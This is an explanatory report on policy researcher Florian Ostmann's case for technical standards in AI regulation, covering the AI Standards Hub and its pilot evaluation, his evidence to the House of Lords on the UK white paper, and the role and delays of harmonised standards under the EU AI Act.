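# Florian Ostmann on technical standards in AI regulation

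## What technical standards are, and Ostmann's work on them

Florian Ostmann is a policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his public work concerns technical standards, which are agreed documents that define an industry's terms or set out how to test its products or run its processes. He led the Alan Turing Institute's work on the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps people find, use and shape standards for AI, and he is now a Distinguished Policy Fellow at the London School of Economics (LSE). He holds that standards can add practical detail to AI regulation and fill gaps where no regulation exists, as long as the people with a stake in AI help write them.

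### Who writes a standard, and how

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed definitions, methods, processes or requirements. Following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. One successful example is GSM, the standard that started digital mobile telephony around the world. Phones built to it could work on many operators' networks.

People in AI policy often use the word more loosely, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) says its meaning "can be nebulous". Ostmann uses it narrowly. On 12 October 2023 he chaired a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, and opened it by limiting the subject to standards from formally recognised standards bodies, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*.

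Several kinds of organisation fit that description. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the UK in both, and in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a UK government strategy for digital standards, also lists the International Telecommunication Union, where governments drive most of the work, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where individuals volunteer on their own behalf. One member of the workshop audience thought the usual focus was too narrow and urged governments to make more use of standards from technical communities such as the IETF.

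At ISO, a standard starts as a proposal on which the national members vote. If enough of them back it, a working group of volunteer experts drafts a text, the members comment, and the group revises it. This repeats until the members vote on a near-final version. Consensus here means that the committee has worked through the substantial objections, not that everyone agrees. Matilda Rhode, then BSI's lead for AI and cyber security, told the workshop that the threshold was two-thirds, which is the share of participating members ISO requires in its formal votes. Those votes follow the discussion of objections and don't replace it.

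Rhode's example was ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management standard for AI. An ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42 developed it, and a BSI committee called ART/1 contributed the British position. In October 2023 the text was a "final draft international standard", on which members could offer only editorial comments, and it came out that December. According to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 has 39 published standards and 46 projects under way.

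### What different standards do

A bank that buys a model to score loan applications may want to know whether the model is robust, meaning that it keeps working when the data shift or contain errors. A terminology standard defines such words so that the bank and its supplier mean the same thing by them. SC 42 has one for AI concepts and terms. A measurement standard prescribes how to test for robustness, as the ISO/IEC 24029 series does for neural networks. To judge whether the model is good enough, the bank also needs a performance threshold, such as a maximum error rate under stated conditions.

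ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a management system standard, so its requirements apply to the organisation. The bank has to set a policy for AI, make named people responsible, assess risks, monitor what happens and correct what goes wrong. It could do all of this well and still run a mediocre model. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, describes the standard as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent", which is more than a management standard can do by itself. At the workshop, Ashley Casovan, then head of the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, more carefully distinguished the evaluation of management systems from what is needed for the product itself.

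Thresholds are the hardest of these to write for AI. Rhode said many of the underlying questions, such as how to find a model's weaknesses, were still open research problems. Sundeep Bhandari of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, asked how anyone would put a number on trustworthiness when so much depends on context. Committees can still set requirements without numbers. The European standard EN 304 223, which the British government helped shape, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems across their life cycle.

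### From a standard to a certificate

The existence of a published standard doesn't show that anyone follows it. Assurance means checking whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria and communicating the result. A bank might audit itself or hire someone to do it. Certification is a narrower form of assurance in which a third party formally states that a product, system or organisation meets a particular standard. Customers need some reason to trust the certifier, so an accreditation body examines the certifier's competence and impartiality.

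ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reported in November 2025, almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, that UKAS had granted its first accreditation for the standard to BSI. BSI also held a Dutch accreditation. It represents the UK in the organisations that wrote the standard, helps to run the Hub that explains it, and sells certification against it, which is a reason to take the impartiality check seriously.

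A voluntary standard can gain force in several ways without any change to its text. A company can write ISO/IEC 42001 into its contracts, so that a supplier who ignores it is in breach. A public authority can make certification a condition of bidding for work. In a negligence case, a court can treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Legislators can refer to standards in a statute, or attach legal benefits to following them, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. Rhode mentioned medical devices as a sector where standards already serve as a pathway towards regulation.

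A small supplier whose largest customer insists on a certificate has much less choice about following a standard than a company that is free to ignore it. This complicates a popular argument, which the UK government makes in *Shaping Tomorrow*, that standards are a more flexible alternative to regulation because they are voluntary and stand outside the law. The argument is reasonable for companies that do have the choice.

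### Ostmann and the AI Standards Hub

At the Turing, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Ostmann was Director of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation. His work there went beyond standards. His LSE profile, *Dr Florian Ostmann*, lists a study of responsible AI in financial services for the Financial Conduct Authority and another on using machine learning to spot modern slavery risks in investments. It also lists a contribution to an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' association that develops standards. He belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts.

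In March 2026, LSE (2026) announced that Ostmann and Chris Thomas, a Turing colleague, had joined its Data Science Institute. Their job is to help deliver a yearly forum and accompanying report on AI and the social sciences, and to expand the institute's work on AI governance, with an emphasis on training policymakers.

Ostmann's work on the Hub is the part of his career most directly concerned with standards. The government promised the Hub in the National AI Strategy of September 2021 and announced a pilot in January 2022, and the Hub launched on 12 October 2022. The Turing led it in partnership with BSI and NPL, and the department now called the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provided about £1.3 million in seed funding. The Turing contributes research, BSI its knowledge of the standards committees, and NPL its expertise in measurement.

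Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables with established AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and people who already worked with standards bodies. They also surveyed more than 300 interested people. In its launch post, the AI Standards Hub reported that every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought they had given them. People who answer a survey about standards presumably already care about them, so the importance ratings may be inflated. The lack of experience is more convincing, since people who didn't take part are unlikely to have more.

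Ostmann told the workshop that people had reported several obstacles. They couldn't easily find out which standards existed or mattered to them, they lacked the skills to take part in drafting, and they struggled to persuade their employers that slow committee work was worth the time. They also wanted someone to work out which standards were missing.

The Hub has four areas of work, each roughly addressing one of these complaints. Its "observatory" consists of two searchable databases, one of published and draft standards and one of AI policies. The Hub also offers training through online courses and live sessions, runs events and forums, including a standing forum for UK regulators, and researches gaps and priorities. The standards database had nearly 300 entries at launch and 346 by the end of the pilot, which helps explain why people felt lost.

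The Hub has continued since its pilot ended and Ostmann left the Turing. It held global summits in London in March 2025 and in Glasgow in March 2026, and the government's 2026 strategy lists it as one way to remove barriers to taking part in standards bodies.

### The pilot evaluation

DSIT commissioned Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, to evaluate the first six months, from October 2022 to March 2023. In *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) judged the pilot "widely successful". They drew on a survey of Hub users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and DSIT, and the partners' own monitoring reports. DSIT, which funded the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews itself, and these supplied most of the evidence from users.

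The most widely repeated figure is that nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK's AI community to influence and engage with standards. Of the 869 account holders, 29 (3.34%) answered the survey, and 25 of them answered this question. Seventeen (68%) were positive, five neutral and three negative. The evaluators counted any score of 6 or above on a scale of 1 to 10 as positive, so a 6 counted the same as a 10.

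The other results look similar. Of 28 people, 61% said the Hub's resources had met their expectations, and 67% of respondents thought the Hub was helping to give the UK a recognised international voice. The Hub was also a good place to collaborate, according to 82.4% of respondents. With at most 29 people answering, that figure can only mean 14 out of 17.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a few different answers would have changed the percentages a lot, and that users who had lost interest were less likely to reply. At the October workshop, however, Nikita Bhangu of DSIT cited 70% of respondents as an early sign of success without giving the sample size.

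Ostmann had said the Hub was meant to change who writes standards, but the survey could not show whether it did, even with many more respondents. It collected users' opinions of the Hub a few months after the launch, with no comparison group. The answers don't show whether more people joined standards committees, whether any draft changed as a result, or whether AI systems got better. Most interviewees said they had no way to judge the Hub's effect on the adoption of standards. The usage figures are firmer, with more than 6,000 database searches and 801 live attendees across 13 events. They suggest that the Hub met a demand for information, but they don't show whether it changed who writes standards.

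### His general case, and where to find it

In his presentation at the workshop, Ostmann said that standards matter as a governance tool because their development is open to all relevant groups, and because they can support regulation or help "to fill regulatory gaps where regulation doesn't exist". He was describing a view that had emerged in UK policy papers, but he plainly shared it. Standards can also supply the detail that broad principles lack.

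He added that although the process was open on paper, participation was unequal, with industry better represented than civil society and large companies better represented than small firms. Standards needed all those perspectives to be "effective and fit for purpose", and he gave this as a core reason for setting up the Hub. This is an unusually candid way to promote standards, since it concedes that the process often falls short of the openness that is supposed to recommend it. He didn't address in that talk a difficulty with his point about gaps, which is that where there is no regulation, a company can ignore the standard unless a customer or a court gives it a reason not to.

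Five days later he gave evidence on standards to a House of Lords committee. That evidence and the workshop transcript are the places to look for his own views. The transcript contains some errors, and an AI tool wrote the summary that Digital Watch prints under his name. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022) quoted the Turing's director, Adrian Smith, and BSI and NPL staff, but not Ostmann. The Hub's launch post and mission description are unsigned and written on behalf of the partnership. *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration* (Alania, 2023), the Hub's article about the workshop, is a colleague's account and deals mainly with what the other panellists said.

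## Standards alongside the UK's principles for regulators

Ostmann's evidence to the House of Lords was about the white paper on AI regulation that the British government published in March 2023. The government had decided against both a general AI law and a new AI regulator. It wanted existing regulators to deal with AI, each in its own field, and expected technical standards to help them.

### The white paper

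The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) sets out five principles for regulators to apply. The first is safety, security and robustness. The second is transparency and explainability, to a degree that suits the risk. The third is fairness, which includes obeying discrimination law. The fourth is accountability and governance, under which someone should answer for a system at every stage from design to use. The fifth is contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision, although the government created no new rights for this.

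The principles had no legal force. The government expected to later give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them, unless monitoring showed that the arrangement worked without the duty. A regulator under that duty would have to show that it had considered the principles, but could then decide that its sector needed no action.

The government chose to rely on existing regulators mainly because the same technology carries different risks in different settings. It didn't want a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop to face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. It thought a single AI regulator would cause confusion and probably clash with the existing expert bodies.

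Dozens of regulators reading the same five principles could easily contradict one another, or each assume that another was handling a problem. Central government therefore took on a set of tasks called the central functions. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that no regulator covered, check that regulators were interpreting the principles consistently, and evaluate the whole arrangement. They would also watch for new developments, advise businesses and the public, support trial schemes for new products, and track how British rules fitted with those abroad. The government would carry out these tasks itself at first and consider an independent body later.

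The government proposed standards as a practical aid, to be used in a "layered approach". Regulators would first encourage general standards for managing AI and its risks, which suit any sector. They would then add standards on a particular problem such as bias. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could recommend a bias standard to firms that score borrowers, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could recommend the same standard to firms that score job applicants. Finally, regulators would encourage standards written for a single sector. They would only "encourage" the use of these standards, and the government attached no legal benefit to following them.

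For an imaginary recruitment company, the government suggested IEEE 7001-2021 on transparency and ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 on bias. The second is a technical report (TR), which gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody could certify the company against it.

### Ostmann's argument to the Lords

Ostmann gave evidence on 17 October 2023 to the Communications and Digital Committee, which was studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The transcript, *Large language models* (2023), also records evidence from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association.

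Lord Kamall asked whether regulators for each sector would handle these models better than a single regulator for all of them. Ostmann thought the real choice was between existing regulators and something new, because some existing bodies already work across sectors, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. He broadly supported the white paper's choice to rely on existing regulators. Much existing law applies to AI even though it wasn't written for AI, and the risks depend on the use. Using a language model to write poetry, for example, carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment, so a regulator that knows the setting may be best placed to design any new rules.

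He then explained how language models strain this arrangement. Much existing regulation is technology-neutral, meaning it specifies the result a firm must achieve for its customers and leaves the method to the firm. The FCA's rules usually work like this, as does the CMA's regulation of fake customer reviews. Such rules don't go out of date when the technology changes. But a regulator that has never needed to examine how products work may not know how to examine a language model, and may not be able to find out how the developer made it. Ostmann thought this made the central functions more important.

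Regulators also differ widely in their powers. Some can write their own rules and demand information from companies, while others can do little of either. Some have to go to court to enforce anything, which is slow. Regulators find it hard to share the results of investigations with one another, a problem Ostmann thought Parliament could fix fairly easily. Many also lack money and skilled staff.

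Companies often use language models through an API, which takes in text and returns the model's answer but gives no information about how the developer trained the model. Regulators would waste a lot of effort if each then approached the same developer with its own questions. Ostmann favoured a common framework for collecting and sharing this information. He also mentioned a proposal for a central register of models, with reports on their capabilities and on incidents.

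Some of this came from research he had co-written. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) examined whether regulators wanted to pool knowledge and resources on AI. Ostmann told the committee that the report rested largely on interviews with regulators, who had felt strongly that a shared body should be independent. Two other Turing researchers, Thomas and Krook, write in *What does the government’s white paper consultation response mean* that the report informed the government's approach to regulators' capacity, the policy Ostmann was judging.

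His case for standards followed from these shortages. A good system of standards and certification, he said, "would take a lot of the burden off regulators", because they could rely on certificates as a signal and spend their time on firms without one. But the field of AI standards was already complicated. Regulators would need to know which standards were relevant to their work and be able to judge whether a certification scheme sent "a sufficient signal". One purpose of the AI Standards Hub was to help them do this.

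A hypothetical example shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms with chatbots, and 20 of the chatbots seriously mislead customers. A strict scheme certifies 72 of the 80 sound firms and only 2 of the 20 bad ones. The regulator can then concentrate on the 26 uncertified firms, which include 18 of the 20 bad ones. A lax scheme, whose certificates could look identical, certifies the same 72 sound firms and 16 of the bad ones. Now 18% of the certified firms are misleading their customers, hardly better than the 20% of firms overall. A regulator that inspected only uncertified firms would miss 16 of the 20 bad ones, so it would do better to ignore the scheme.

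To tell the two schemes apart, someone has to examine a sample of certified firms, which takes AI expertise that many regulators lack. Accreditation helps to show that the certifier is competent, but not that the standard measures what the regulator cares about. Ostmann's argument survives this problem, because judging one scheme is less work than inspecting 100 firms, and a central team could do it for several regulators. But regulators still have to pay for some expertise, since they need it before they can safely rely on a certificate.

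### A chatbot built on someone else's model

Ostmann gave the example of a financial firm whose customer-service chatbot relies on a model like ChatGPT. The FCA regulates the firms inside its "perimeter", which tend to be companies that use AI systems, while the developer of the model is usually outside it. If the chatbot breaks the FCA's rules, the firm is responsible and can't pass that responsibility to the developer. Ostmann worried that the firm might be unable to check the system properly, because it may not learn how the developer built the model or used data. He thought developers might need a push from regulation or legislation to share this information, and pointed to a proposal in the draft EU AI Act.

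Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage early without a charge. The firm can read the chatbot's conversations, try out thousands of test questions, correct the documents that the chatbot draws on, and send difficult questions to a human. But it may have no way of knowing what the developer trained the model on or which faults the developer found before release. The firm's corrections may also stop working if the developer updates the model.

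Ostmann didn't take the example as far as certification. What a certificate would add depends on who holds it and what it covers:

| What the FCA has in front of it | What it could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer has a working system for assessing risks and correcting faults, in the part of the business that the certificate covers | Whether the model gives correct answers about mortgages |
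| The firm's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 | Named people at the firm are responsible for its AI and monitor it | How often the chatbot is wrong |
| A test of the chatbot to an agreed standard | How often this version gave wrong answers to a set of questions | Whether that holds for other questions, or after the next update |
| Documents from the developer in a standard format | Whatever the format covers, such as sources of data and known faults | Whether the documents are accurate, unless someone checks |

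The test comes closest to showing how the firm treats its customers, which is what the FCA wants to know. The documents would help the firm most, since it could otherwise only ask the developer and hope for an answer. But a voluntary standard doesn't oblige the developer to produce them, and a single firm may have little power to insist.

The CMA and the ICO can oversee developers only on issues within their remits, so some problems that arise in development may not be any regulator's responsibility. Ostmann thought there might be value in "at the very least, transparency or reporting requirements" to keep information flowing, and said that legislation might be needed to make companies label AI-generated output. He supported standards as an addition to law, but in this case he seems to have thought the law needed strengthening first.

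### Birtwistle's objections

Birtwistle agreed that it made sense to regulate AI close to where people use it. But he objected that this only works if regulators have enough money and power, coordinate with one another, and together cover every area where AI matters. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), which his organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, published that summer, had found "significant gaps" and made 18 recommendations.

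Ostmann called the proposed duty on regulators "very minimalistic" and reported that some regulators privately doubted it would change their decisions. The duty is hard to defend against this criticism, since by the government's own account a regulator could fulfil it without taking any action. He suggested making regulators report to Parliament against measurable objectives.

There were also gaps between sectors, with no British regulator for recruitment or employment, or for parts of central government such as benefits and tax administration. The government had imagined several bodies writing joint guidance on AI in recruitment, but this would not settle who checks that employers follow it. The gaps are also a problem for Ostmann's argument about certificates. A certificate saves a regulator work only where there is a regulator to do the rest, and without one a job applicant has to trust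 the certifier.

Birtwistle's largest concern was that most regulators had little power over model developers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is an exception, because it can follow a medical device back to the developer of the model inside it. Even so, it could demand that the model not discriminate only when the model is part of a medical device, and couldn't require the same change for the model's other users. Birtwistle expected companies to make voluntary commitments at the AI safety summit two weeks later, and wanted these to eventually become the basis of legal accountability. The government had conceded in the white paper that language models were unlikely to fall directly under any single regulator, but thought it premature to act.

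Ostmann didn't dispute much of this. He said the approach was "demanding in its conditions for success" and that he hadn't meant to play this down earlier. He also described the same gap around developers in his account of the chatbot. Birtwistle thought audit and assurance would be very important, and his institute had taken no position on whether a new body should fill the gaps. They differed mainly in emphasis. Ostmann thought the reasons for the white paper's approach still held for language models, while Birtwistle thought the UK lacked what the approach needed to succeed. Both can be right, but Birtwistle's point was more urgent in 2023, because the government itself had found that many regulators lacked expertise in AI, including in how to use technical standards.

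### Matching standards to the principles

Regulators would first need to know which standards are relevant to them, and Ostmann's colleague Christopher Thomas led research on this at the Hub. Early in 2024, more than a year after the Hub's launch, Thomas wrote in *AI Standards Hub research update* that regulators' awareness of standards was still low.

His team first studied how the principles relate to one another and to existing law. Transparency makes it easier to hold someone accountable, for example, but it can conflict with security. Fairness means different things in the Equality Act and in data protection law. The researchers then searched for relevant standards by keyword and classified each by whether it related to a principle directly or indirectly, helped or hindered that principle, and covered all or only part of it. They also noted whether the standard contained requirements,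 which a certifier can check, or only recommendations. The team planned to add case studies and publish a report with recommendations.

The FCA could use a map like this to narrow several hundred standards to a shortlist. The map wouldn't show whether firms that follow the shortlisted standards treat people more fairly, because the researchers compared the text of the standards with the principles.

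### From the 2024 response to the end of 2026

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published in February, is the UK government's response to its consultation. The government kept the principles non-statutory for the time being. It had begun to set up the central functions, with a new team to monitor risks, and promised a steering committee and a review of regulators' powers. It asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It also said it would keep supporting work on standards and assurance to build public trust.

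Regulators would get £10 million to develop their skills and tools, or about £700,000 each if split evenly among those 14 bodies. Birtwistle had told the Lords to think in tens of millions of pounds a year, which he said was the cost of regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money but said that regulators would need more, and they found the new guidance on the principles rather general. The government moved some way towards Birtwistle's position on developers. It made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but didn't commit to a date.

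Labour won the election that July, and in June 2026 its government published a Digital Standards Strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow*. The government committed to making standards a normal part of "the regulatory and policy toolkit" and to training officials to use them. This is close to what Ostmann had asked for, but the training is for the government's own policy and delivery teams, and the plan for it doesn't mention independent regulators such as the FCA, which would have to decide whether to trust a certificate. The government also promised to report on its progress every year.

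In February 2026 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly reported from the hearing that regulators still needed more money and closer cooperation, both of which Ostmann had called for in 2023. In September the committee went further with *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which calls for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

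The government answered on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed an AI bill, for which the government has set no timetable. In an announcement published that day by the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham promised that the government's AI Security Institute would publish details of "new international standards" before the next G20 meeting. These may not be standards in Ostmann's sense, because a government institute is proposing them for discussion between governments, and the announcement does not mention ISO, BSI or any other standards body.

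On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further than Burnham. He argued that a British law on the most advanced models could leave the country without access to them, and that testing before release shouldn't become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). The same objection might apply to the reporting requirements Ostmann had suggested, although handing over documents is much less demanding than submitting to a test. Ostmann doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 strategy or on the arguments over a bill.

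However, the government hasn't ruled out every legal power over developers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament agrees, the government could examine the developer behind a bank's chatbot, though a cyber security law seems poorly suited to dealing with wrong answers about mortgages.

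## Standards with legal effect under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the law. The British government attached no legal benefit to following a technical standard. Ostmann spoke to the Lords while the Act was still a draft, and he said little about it. But the Act is a harder test of his case than the white paper, because much more depends on the standards.

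### From the Act to the presumption of conformity

The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and judging creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market is its "provider". Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, give users information, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named people to carry all this out.

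These articles mostly use general terms, and the EU expects harmonised standards to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and later revised it to fit the final Act. It asked for standards in ten areas, according to the Commission's FAQ. Most match the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the others cover quality management and the checks that a system must pass before sale.

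JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies, such as BSI. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that hundreds of experts from 35 countries take part. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text. Outsiders can see little of this work, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

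After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it complies, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect until it is cited. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement. Under Article 40, the authorities must presume that a system following the cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

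In a reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong. The Commission explains in its own answers to common questions that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If an authority suspects that a hiring tool breaks the Act even though it follows every relevant standard, the authority has to prove it, and may succeed. An authority can also order a provider to deal with a serious risk from a system that complies with the Act.

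Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may instead interpret the Act for itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. But it must still meet the same requirements, describe its own solutions in detail in the technical documentation, and be ready to defend them. If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

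For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system whether or not it follows a standard. But an independent body must check biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards or common specifications.

### Risk management, from Article 9 to a standard

Under Article 9, a company that develops a model to score loan applications must identify the known and foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate how serious these risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what it learns once the model is in use. It must also adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks. The company has to repeat this process throughout the system's life, and test the model against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

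The law firm Skadden pointed out in *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that the Act doesn't specify what makes a measure appropriate and targeted. The developer might reasonably ask which risks it has to look for, how much testing is enough, and what evidence an authority will accept.

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, said the standard should add clear requirements for the process and its outcomes, along with criteria for testing whether the measures work. The developer should end up with documented evidence that it has found and dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks. The JRC didn't expect the standard to prescribe a particular remedy for every system.

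For the loan model, such a standard might require the developer to compare error rates between groups. Suppose a test on past customers who repaid their loans shows that the model would have refused 5% of the men and 9% of the women. The developer would have to compare that gap with a limit it had set and justified in advance, change the model if the gap was too large, test again, and keep the records. The standard would probably not set the limit.

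JTC 21 couldn't simply adopt an international standard for risk management. The JRC found that the ISO and IEC work mostly deals with risks to the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it loses a little business, so it could rate the problem as minor if it looks only at its own objectives, even though she may lose the chance to buy a home. The Commission had a similar objection to ISO/IEC 42001, whose goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system in Article 17, so it asked for a new standard for quality management too.

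The JRC was advising a committee that was still drafting, so the finished text may differ. The committee's draft on risk management is numbered prEN 18228, where "pr" means the standard is not yet final.

### The delay and the new dates

The standards were due in August 2025, a year before the rules for Annex III systems would have taken effect, but Smith reported that year that the standards would be delayed until 2026. The JRC had already found in 2024 that disagreements over the standards' content and scope were making it hard for the committees to reach decisions. Smith also described heated disputes over working methods and participation. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The measures allowed a draft to be published directly after the national members approved it in the first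 full vote.

Companies had meanwhile warned that they would have too little time. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the time needed to implement a single standard at 6 to 12 months. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel expected most standards at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, which would have left roughly 6 to 8 months before the August 2026 deadline. They called for at least 12 more months and estimated that compliance would cost smaller companies about €200,000 a year or more.

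These figures come from interested parties. The German AI Association, an industry group, produced the study with the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm that has invested in both Mistral and Helsing. The summary counts about 35 planned standards, while Smith thinks figures as high as 40 badly overstate the number that support the Act. But the complaint about time didn't depend on the exact count, because even one standard could have taken longer to implement than the timetable allowed.

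In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards or other support were available, with a final date in case they never came. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and changed the timetable as follows:

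| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave the late standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The effect may last well beyond the extra 12 or 16 months, because systems on the market before the new dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling its loan model in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

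CEN and CENELEC adopted the first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 appears to have been the only standard cited for the Act by early December. The logging standard was still a draft in July, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows.

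EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the European Commission's request, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything". It mainly supports Article 17, but the Commission's revised request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, so there is some doubt about how much legal protection the standard gives. A company could follow it closely and still have no presumption that its loan model treats applicants fairly.

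If CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, and the Commission again takes three months to cite them, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months left. They can start work before the citation, but they will have to implement several standards at once. The schedule is still tight by the Kilian study's estimate.

### What Ostmann has said about the Act

In his chatbot example, Ostmann pointed the Communications and Digital Committee to a duty in the draft Act for developers to share information with the companies that use their systems. The final Act contains two such duties. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the organisations that use it about its accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to give documentation to companies that build on them.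 Article 53 suits Ostmann's example better, since a chatbot that only answers questions about mortgages is probably not high-risk. But the Commission left the duties for general-purpose models out of its request for standards, so the information sharing Ostmann wanted doesn't depend on harmonised standards. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, which carries no presumption of conformity.

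He also mentioned that the EU was among those planning to make companies label AI-generated output. The Act's marking duty began to apply in August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

At the same hearing, Katherine Holden of techUK criticised the EU for having to rework its draft in a hurry when generative AI arrived. Ostmann spoke next and agreed with "all the points that have been made", but then talked about inclusive processes and international alignment. His general agreement is weak evidence of what he thought of the Act. No known statement by him addresses harmonised standards or what they mean for British firms. The AI Standards Hub published Smith's post about them, but the views in it are Smith's.

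### Whether his case holds in both places

Ostmann argued that standards add detail to broad rules, and this argument is stronger in the EU. A British firm may face no consequences if it declines to follow a bias standard that its regulator recommends. A European provider that declines must still work out for itself how to satisfy Article 9, which gives it a good reason to use the standard. The difference is clearest in hiring, which has no regulator in Britain, while the Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk and requires national authorities to enforce the rules.

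The drawback of giving standards legal effect is that the law may have to wait until the standards are finished. The EU postponed the rules when the European standards were late, whereas a late standard in Britain leaves regulators with one fewer document to recommend.

Ostmann's argument that certification would reduce regulators' work applies less well under the Act, because most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems and don't need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority can investigate whether a provider followed the standard. If the provider did follow it but the standard is weak, the authority has to build a case against the system, whereas a British regulator can ignore a standard it distrusts.

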